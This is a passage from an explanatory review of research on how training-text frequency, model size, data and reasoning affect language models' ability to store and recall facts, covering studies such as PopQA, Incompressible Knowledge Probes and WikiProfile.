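The researchers estimated how often the fact that Dante was born in Florence appeared in a model's training text by counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with software that recognises people, places and things, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same text.

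The accuracy of the largest model, BLOOM, on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about ten matching documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, this model, which has 176 billion parameters, was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million.

The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. The researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting the two names together still predicted accuracy better than counting either one alone. Among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning only one of them didn't predict accuracy.

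People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on those that had only a few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

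The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training overall. Less training can't easily explain why the damage was concentrated in questions that had lost the most documents.

For Natural Questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. Extending that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could look up the answer. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, much too far to trust the trend to hold. The BLOOM models were also all trained on the same text, so the estimate doesn't account for any improvement a developer might get by changing it.

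### Famous and obscure subjects

Counting documents is slow, and impossible when a developer keeps the training text secret. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views instead, assuming that people write more about subjects that many people look up. They turned database entries into PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure.

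Almost all the benefit of size came from questions about popular subjects. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, while GPT-Neo scored 16% with 20 billion parameters and 15% with 6 billion.

Even those low scores partly reflect guessing. A model can often infer someone's country from their name, and it can sometimes get an object's colour right by answering "red". Popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about countries, but a large one on questions about who directed a film.

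Kandpal and colleagues call the benefit of size for rare facts large, while Mallen and colleagues found hardly any. The two teams define rarity differently, and Mallen and colleagues compared a narrower range of model sizes. At either rate of improvement, though, no model anyone could have built at the time would have learned most rare facts through size alone.

*NanoKnow* found the same effect of frequency in small models trained entirely on one public collection of web pages. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. Models with 561 million parameters showed no such increase, which the researchers attribute to a lack of capacity. But these models answered only about 2% of questions correctly even when the prompt included a training passage containing the answer, so they may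 just have been unable to answer questions.

Frequency isn't the only property of a fact that matters. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) gives the example of two company headquarters. A model recalls NVIDIA's more easily than Apple's, because "apple" also appears in many passages that have nothing to do with the company. The researchers combined frequency and specificity in one measure, the mutual information between a subject *s* and an answer *o*:

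$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

*P(s)* is the share of paragraphs that contain the subject, *P(o)* the share that contain the answer, and *P(s,o)* the share that contain both. Suppose two companies each appear with their home city in one paragraph in a million, and each city appears in one in 10,000. If the first company's name appears in one paragraph in 100,000, the fraction is 1,000. If the second company's name is also an everyday word and appears in one paragraph in 1,000, the fraction is only 10. The mutual information is three times as high for the first company.

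To test the measure, the researchers trained three models with up to 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, at a cost of $560,000. They tested these and a fourth model on 12,468 facts. The number of paragraphs containing both the subject and the answer explained 68% to 75% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model, while mutual information explained 78% to 84%.

An adjustment for model size raised this to between 84% and 86%. But each of these fits covers a single model of fixed size, so the adjustment can only have changed the shape of the curve. The improvement therefore isn't evidence about the effect of size.

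### Asking 38 models for references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted one formula to many models of different sizes. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" and "climate change" down to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references.

References are a convenient test because researchers can check them against a catalogue. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, publication and identifier with online records. Correct details raised the score and contradicted ones lowered it. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier, would score 0.6 out of 1. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to measure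 quality.

The first author co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors arranged a check by human reviewers. The service's ratings matched the reviewers' 94% of the time. It never labeled an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, each with at least one mistake.

For the main analysis, Smith and colleagues used 16 models from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. The formula is

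$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*P* is the number of parameters in billions. *S* is the number of works on the topic listed in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The best fit has *α* = 1.48, *β* = 0.46 and *γ* = −5.19.

OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the expression in brackets is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19, or about 0.34, which gives a predicted quality of 0.58. The table shows the predictions for this topic and two narrower ones.

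| Parameters | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) | Malaria prevention (13,463 works) | Climate change (1.2 million works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Within single families, the researchers report that 74% to 94% of the variation is explained. Those figures are less impressive than they look because they use one average score per model, with only three to six models in a family. Averaging over topics removes much of the scatter. When the researchers did the same for all 16 models, size alone explained 79%.

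Much of the remaining variation in scores must come from differences in training. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32 on average, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 0.05. The formula has no term for how much text a model was trained on, or what kind.

The smallest models had learned the format of a reference but few actual references. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The small Qwen model used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in every topic.

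### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues base their explanation of the formula on how a network might store more facts than it has dimensions. Each fact can be pictured as an arrow in a space with *N* dimensions. At most *N* arrows can all be at right angles to each other, so a model that stores more than *N* facts has to let some arrows overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of every fact whose arrow overlaps with it.

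This interference is the noise. Two random arrows typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. The signal is the strength with which the model has stored the fact, which grows as the fact appears more often in training. A model recalls the fact if

$$\text{signal}(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *f* is the fact's frequency. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise, so it can recall rarer facts. If signal and noise both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of one term for size and one for frequency, like the sum inside the formula.

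The researchers call this a motivation for the formula rather than a derivation, and they chose *σ* because it stays between 0 and 1. The good fit doesn't establish that interference is the cause. Pan and colleagues predict a similar frequency cut-off by assuming only that models have limited capacity and use it for common facts first.

Citation counts support the account's claim about frequency. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models still recalled famous papers but also recalled less famous ones.

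### What the number of works leaves out

*S* is a weak substitute for how often a fact appears in training text, which Smith and colleagues couldn't inspect for any of the models. OpenAlex counts papers, not mentions of them, and a paper isn't mentioned a thousand times as often when its topic has a thousand times as many papers. The models could also pick any ten references, and a larger topic gave them more papers to choose from. It is easier to think of ten famous papers on climate change than on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

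Because the fitted *α* is 3.2 times as large as *β*, a model with ten times as many parameters should do equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many papers. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, which controlled how often each fact appeared, a model ten times as large could learn facts that were only about 14 times as rare. The two results would agree if a topic with 1,600 times as many papers mentioned each fact about 14 times as often. *β* therefore should not be read as the effect of repeating a fact.

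The same caution applies to the paper's forecast. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest average score of the 38 models, at 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate from their formula that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout too. The rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates apply only if developers add parameters without changing the training text, but a few more documents about rural schools might raise the score as much.

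### More parameters or more text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found the best balance for average loss. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* whether factual questions and computer code have the same best balance.

The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. The lowest level was enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens or a 500-million-parameter model on 2 billion. At each level, they measured the loss on the correct answers to factual questions and coding problems, then fitted a curve to the results to find the model size with the lowest loss. They developed their predictions on one set of tests and checked them on another.

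The best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for predicting text in general, and it trained on fewer tokens. The best model for code was smaller and trained on more tokens.

The training mixture might explain this difference. About 58% of it was text rich in facts and only 20% was code, so the models might have needed more tokens simply to get enough code. The researchers varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. A larger share of either kind of text raised the best model size for that kind, so the mixture explained part of the difference. But when they compared facts and code at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for facts, and the gap widened as the shares increased. The best sizes matched only when the mixture contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

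The researchers suggest that code is easier to compress. A model can use one rule of Python in millions of programs, but a composer's birthplace only when that composer comes up. But they tested the mixtures only at the lowest level of compute, because repeating the experiment at every level would have required more than a thousand additional models. Factual text is also harder to identify than code, which made those results noisier.

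For a given amount of compute, the best model for learning facts has somewhat more parameters than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, though apparently far fewer than Gopher had. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about the same compute, but it scored 14 points lower on TriviaQA. It was trained on only about one token per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar difference by another method. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts in each layer from 8 to 256, keeping the number of parameters used for each token fixed. TriviaQA scores kept rising with more experts, but scores on school mathematics problems peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter and then fell.

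This difference remained even with further trial-and-error training on mathematics or more computation when answering. Extra storage therefore seems to help a model recall facts even without more computation per token, while mathematics seems to depend more on that computation and on having enough text per parameter.

### Facts without sentences

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, studied how large a model would have to be to get nearly all of its training facts right. They used a database in which Google stores facts. Each entry has three parts, such as an album, the relation "track", and the name of a song. The researchers trained models directly on these entries, with markers in place of grammar, so the models had almost nothing to learn but facts. Each fact appeared once in each pass through the data.

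They then gave each model the first two parts of an entry and counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data. To get the hallucination rate down to 5% or less, a model had to be about ten times the size that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for that amount of training. With the number of tokens fixed, ten times the parameters means about ten times the compute. The models also needed at least 20 passes over the data, while developers usually make only one or a few.

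The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, still got about 5% of its training facts wrong after the longest training on the smallest dataset, which had 6.5 million facts. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the figure for 100 exposures to invented biographies, the model should have had room for about 250 bits per fact, far more than the 16 bits in a birth date. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain all of the errors.

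Some of the errors came from how the model picked its answers. The researchers sampled its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes gave an unlikely one. When it always gave the most probable answer, the error rate fell to about 1.5%, but it named fewer of the songs on an album because it kept repeating the same ones. Hron and colleagues point out that a model can easily make fewer errors by making fewer claims.

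More data lowers the loss on ordinary text, but in this study, ten times as many facts raised the error rate for a model of the same size after the same number of passes over the data. Learning one fact seldom helped with another, so extra facts mostly added to what the model had to memorise. On facts absent from the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time, and these errors tended to increase beyond about 20 passes. The researchers also trained other models to detect the errors. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were harder to detect.

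The figure of ten times applies to this unusual kind of data. Web text repeats many facts in different words, which should reduce the number of passes a model needs, but the model must also learn much besides facts from it. The models were also small, and the study covers only errors about facts in their training data.

### What parameters, text and repetition each buy

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of mentions independently, which none of these studies of real facts did. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted biographies, quiz questions and other passages into that text between 0 and 256 times each. They chose each passage's count at random, so frequent facts weren't also easier ones.

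The 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted text after fewer repetitions than the smaller one. Extra parameters therefore let a model learn a fact from fewer mentions, as well as store more facts. This fits Chang, Park and colleagues' finding that the larger of two OLMo models gained more from each exposure.

Adding text that doesn't mention a fact makes a model less likely to retain that fact. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues spread the same number of copies of a text over 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, the models remembered it less well. Sixteen copies appear about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller training set and once every 31 billion in the larger one, which gives the model more time to forget between copies.

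However, adding ordinary web text usually adds more mentions of a fact. If a developer doubles the amount of similar text, the fact appears twice as many times, at the same average spacing. The extra mentions help the model learn the fact unless it forgets the fact between mentions.

The timing of the mentions matters too. By the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model retained none of the inserted text if all the copies had appeared in the first quarter. It retained more if they had appeared in the last quarter than if they had been spread throughout. Lu and colleagues also found that facts learned later overwrote earlier ones.

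Repeating training text helps a model learn facts more than it helps lower average loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a formula for loss in which each further pass over the same text adds less than the last, and the text never counts for more than a fixed multiple of its original length. But a single pass may contain only one mention of a rare fact, and the models Lu and colleagues trained kept storing more facts for hundreds of passes.

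Developers can repeat facts in the training data without repeating all of it. In the *Hubble* experiment, the inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the models did as well on general tests as models trained without it. After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography.

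The model was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. Training on reworded copies instead of identical ones improved recall from the name alone, at least for biographies that appeared many times. The model had stored many of these details but didn't always produce them in response to a short question.

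## Missing facts and unreachable facts: two tests of current models

A model that gets a birthplace wrong may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it. Researchers call storing a fact encoding and producing it on request recall. A quiz score doesn't distinguish the two failures, but a developer needs to know which is more common because they have different remedies. Adding parameters or training text can supply a missing fact, but if the model already holds the fact, the developer needs a better way to retrieve it.

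Two tests published in 2026 seem to give opposite results. In one, models needed more parameters to answer more obscure questions, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. In the other, the strongest models had stored almost all the facts in the test but often failed to recall them.

### Seven levels of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked 201 models from 27 developers 1,400 factual questions, divided into seven levels of 200. The table gives an example question from each level and the percentage of that level's questions that each of three models got right. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and GPT-5.5 is one of the strongest models in the test.

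| Level | Example | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 81 | 98 | 100 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 48 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 9 | 64 | 99 |
| 4 | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 1 | 36 | 96 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 1 | 15 | 95 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1 | 6 | 67 |
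| 7 | Country that contains Tadekho Hill | 1 | 8 | 20 |

GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest levels. It couldn't supply the hard ones, because a model can't write a question about a fact it hasn't learned. Even when Li requested more obscure facts, about 82% of its questions ended up in those two levels. All the questions in the top three levels come from Wikidata or records of computer-science research. The questions from research records ask for a scientist's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that scientist.

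Li set the levels using six models of increasing strength, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A level-four question, for example, is one that the fourth model got right but the third got wrong. Level seven contains the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, since these were probably ambiguous. But dropping them favours questions that separate small models from large ones, so size might matter less for obscure facts in general than for the ones Li kept.

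### More parameters help, but newer models don't know more

The analysis of size uses 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line fits their scores well:

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

*A* is the average share of correct answers over the seven levels, and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The line predicts a score of 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 54% for 70 billion and 69% for 700 billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores.

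The rise is steady because different levels improve at different sizes. Most models get nearly all of level one right, so extra parameters hardly help there. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 30 points on level four but only about 2 on level seven. Pan and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of pattern, with larger models reaching rarer facts.

Forty-one of the 93 models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their experts, and so only some of their parameters, for each token. The total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores, while the number active for each token explained 41%. This makes sense if different experts store different facts. It also agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, in which a mixture of experts stored nearly as much knowledge per parameter as an ordinary model.

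Newer models also benefit from improved methods. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a rule for how quickly these improvements raise ability per parameter. It defines a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to the rule, the best density available doubles about every three and a half months, so a model could match one from a year earlier that is more than ten times its size. These densities are relative to the reference model, and they come from widely used benchmarks that mix knowledge with reasoning.

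To see whether the rule holds for obscure facts, Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it held, models of a given size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over a similar period, models of the same size gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 7 on the exam questions in MMLU. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, scores hardly changed, though only ten models had published results.

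The data are still consistent with some progress. The upper end of Li's range is 4 points a year, about what a model would gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters.

Li's explanation is that facts are incompressible, so a model has to store each town's founding year separately. That is true, but the models had not necessarily run out of room for these facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold roughly a million times as much information as the answers to all 1,400 questions. It fails to learn them because other text competes for its capacity or because its training text seldom mentions them. Newer models' training data may include much more mathematics and code without mentioning Eliot, Maine, any more often. Developers might therefore raise the score by adding text about small towns, without adding parameters.

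Li's results also show that mentions of a place don't help a model much if they leave out the fact in question. For the places and institutions with the widest coverage on Wikipedia, models got 73% of the questions about names right but only 47% of those about founding years. For the most obscure ones, they got 30% and 26% right. Founding years were easier for journals than for towns with similar coverage, probably because references to a journal often include dates, while a town may appear in thousands of weather reports and football results that never mention when it was founded.

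### Flawed questions and a floor under the scores

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention mainly for estimating how many parameters commercial models have, a number that companies keep secret. Li inferred it from each model's score. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan repeated the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) and found two serious problems.

One problem was the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder levels. In 86 of these, the researcher being asked about shared a name with at least one other cited researcher. Another question asks which country Cape Simpson is in. The listed answer is Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. A question about the highest peak in Bangladesh has an outdated answer.

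The other problem was the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing, so a model that got 10% of a level right and 90% wrong would score −80%. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero.

This floor mostly helped small models, which guess more often. When Sturgeon and Chan removed it, the average score fell from about 5% to −39% for models with under 1 billion parameters, but only from 57% to 51% for those with over 500 billion. The line relating score to size became much steeper, so the same difference in score implied a smaller difference in size. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters in the first version, 1.5 trillion after both corrections and 4.7 trillion in Li's revised paper.

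Three findings survived the critique:

- Scores rise strongly with size among open models, although the share of variation that size explains ranges from 78% to 92%, depending on the method.
- Models of the same size have not improved over time. This held when Sturgeon and Chan allowed for differences between developers and between families of models, and with or without the floor.
- In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict knowledge better than active ones.

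Sturgeon and Chan think the paper exaggerates the last of these. Most of the mixtures use between 10 billion and 40 billion parameters per token, and such a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. When they compared prediction errors instead, active parameters did only about 13% worse than total parameters.

They also disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law. The law was not meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result shows a limit to the law rather than an error in it.

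Li accepted the criticisms and conceded that the method can't yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers, so the floor has no effect, and it gives a range for each estimated size. It also leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Sturgeon and Chan had flagged more, partly because they counted a researcher's name as ambiguous if a namesake had at least 50 citations, while Li required at least 100. Without a penalty, a model that admits it doesn't know scores no better than one that invents an answer, so the scores may understate what cautious models know.

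Some wrong answers may also concern facts that a model has stored but can't recall. Li asked each question once, without context, so the test can't detect these cases.

### One fact, ten questions

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to tell missing facts from unreachable ones. The test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

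One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers give it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and let it continue the text. A second encoding test gives the model the same passage, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Both tests recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact.

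For the recall tests, the researchers remove the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the others. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

The researchers asked each of 13 models every question eight times. Another language model marked the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

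The researchers ran the recall tests twice, once without reasoning and once with it. Reasoning, also called thinking, means that a model writes intermediate text before its answer. The researchers didn't allow it in the encoding tests, because a model might use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

The table shows the results for six of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Facts encoded | Encoded and recalled immediately | Share of encoded facts recalled immediately | Known with or without reasoning |
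|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 74 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 65 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 47 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 37 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 24 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 6 | 1.9 |

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning first, even though they had encoded them.

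Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves encoding more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of all facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall even with reasoning rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. However, the larger models had encoded far more facts, so there were more they could fail to recall. Recall also improved with size in this family. The smallest model immediately recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47%.

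Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from their definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding questions, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time. It would seem to have a serious recall problem even though the recall questions were no harder for it than the encoding questions.

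The real questions aren't independent, so this example overstates the effect. But GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for only 65%. About half of its failures to recall a fact immediately therefore come from requiring answers in both directions. The other half are harder to dismiss, because GPT-5 could complete the passage but couldn't reliably answer a direct question about the fact. This happened for about one encoded fact in six.

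### Rare facts and the reversal curse

Recall was worst for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. It immediately recalled 85% of the encoded popular facts but only 63% of the encoded rare ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers, who saw many mistakes about rare facts, may have mistaken some recall failures for missing knowledge.

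Many models also have difficulty with reverse questions. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to name the famous band that played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues, who called this the reversal curse, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. One explanation is that next-token training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, so text that mentions Oasis first gives it little practice at predicting Oasis from the Boardwalk.

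In WikiProfile, GPT-5 immediately recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were slightly easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but can't always recall it in reverse.

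The multiple-choice results don't fully establish this. Given "Love and Money" as one of four options, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, using only the connection from band to bassist that it learned from the original text. The results do show that the model has the information needed to answer, so the reversal curse still counts as a failure of recall. But it may also be a failure to store the connection in the direction the question requires.

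### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall immediately. Reasoning helped most where recall had been worst. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of only 2 points between the two types of question.

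These questions require no calculation or chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with or without reasoning. Two of the researchers also worked on WikiProfile.

In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this filler contains no useful information, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on those in EntityQuestions. Including the sentence only once helped less. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for computation that it can't complete in a single step. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and it never matched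 that of real reasoning.

In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. The model then answered without reasoning. This produced most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of many attempts was correct. A model that first recalls other facts about Oasis in Manchester may thus be more likely to recall the Boardwalk. Recalling facts while reasoning can also lead to errors, because models that invented a fact in their reasoning were more likely to give a false answer.

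Allowing many attempts makes it easier to get an answer right by luck, especially if reasoning leads a model to try a wider range of answers. Calderon and colleagues checked for this by looking at how consistently each model answered. Reasoning made most of the models trained for it more consistent, so luck can't be the main explanation. The three larger Gemma 3 models had no such training. When prompted to reason step by step, they got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, so telling a model to think first may not be enough to improve its recall.

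### Does completing a passage prove that a model has stored the fact?

The argument that models have a recall problem depends on the encoding test, and a model might pass that test by guessing. The passages have a median length of 100 words and contain plenty of clues. The one about Love and Money gives the band's style, home city, founding year and the names of three other members. Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject facts that seemed guessable. This and other checks removed about two-thirds of the candidates, but they don't report how often a model could guess the remaining facts. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would measure this, since any correct answer would have to be a guess.

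Some evidence suggests that guessing isn't the main explanation. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If the encoding test measured only luck, the two rates should be about the same. However, the same pattern could appear if some facts are easier to guess than others, both from a passage and through reasoning.

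A model could also have memorised the wording of a passage without learning the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Something similar happened with the biographies in the *Hubble* experiment, where training on reworded copies helped. Some of the recall failures in WikiProfile may have the same cause. If so, developers could reduce them by presenting each fact in more ways during training, as well as by teaching models to reason.

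### What larger models would add

WikiProfile and Li's questions cover very different facts. WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which contain what editors considered most important, and developers usually train models on Wikipedia. Li's hardest questions concern things that few people write about. The strongest models may well have stored nearly everything in WikiProfile and still lack most of the facts needed for Li's hardest questions.

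The results between these extremes are less clear because Li's scores don't distinguish failures of storage from failures of recall. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39% to 66% on level five and from 8% to 15% on level seven. Unless the model was guessing, it had stored many facts that it couldn't recall without reasoning. But across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, the average gain over all levels was only 2.3 points. Li takes this as a sign that reasoning helps with recall but can't supply missing facts. The average is hard to interpret, because reasoning also made some models decline to answer more often.

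For facts like those in WikiProfile, a larger version of Gemini 3 Pro could gain at most 2 points by encoding more of them. Recalling every fact already encoded would add about 26 points without reasoning, or 11 with it. Extra parameters could still help, because the larger Gemma 3 models also recalled more of what they had encoded. Reasoning might achieve the same with less compute, since a developer can use it only for questions that need it, but a model can't always identify those questions.

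The case for larger models is stronger for obscure facts. Size is the only property in Li's data associated with large, consistent gains. But by Li's formula, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need ten times as many, or 16 trillion, to gain another 16 points, and no open model is large enough to show whether the trend continues that far.

Researchers could find out how many of the obscure facts are missing by testing models as WikiProfile does. They would need models of several sizes trained on the same public text, so that they could find and count the passages that mention each fact. For each fact, they would compare how often a model completes the passage correctly and how often it correctly answers a question about the fact, with and without reasoning. They could estimate the rate of lucky guesses by testing the models on similar passages about facts that the training text never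 mentions.

If small models could complete the passage about Eliot, Maine, but not answer a question about when the town began, better recall would help more than extra parameters. If only the large models could complete the passage, the small ones would be missing the fact, and reasoning wouldn't help them. Training the same models on invented facts, each repeated a known number of times, would also show whether a larger model needs fewer mentions to store a fact, fewer to recall it, or both.

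## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday, or can't recall it, often gives a date instead of answering "I don't know". Lacking a fact and stating a false one in its place are separate failures, and a developer can reduce the second without teaching the model more facts.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

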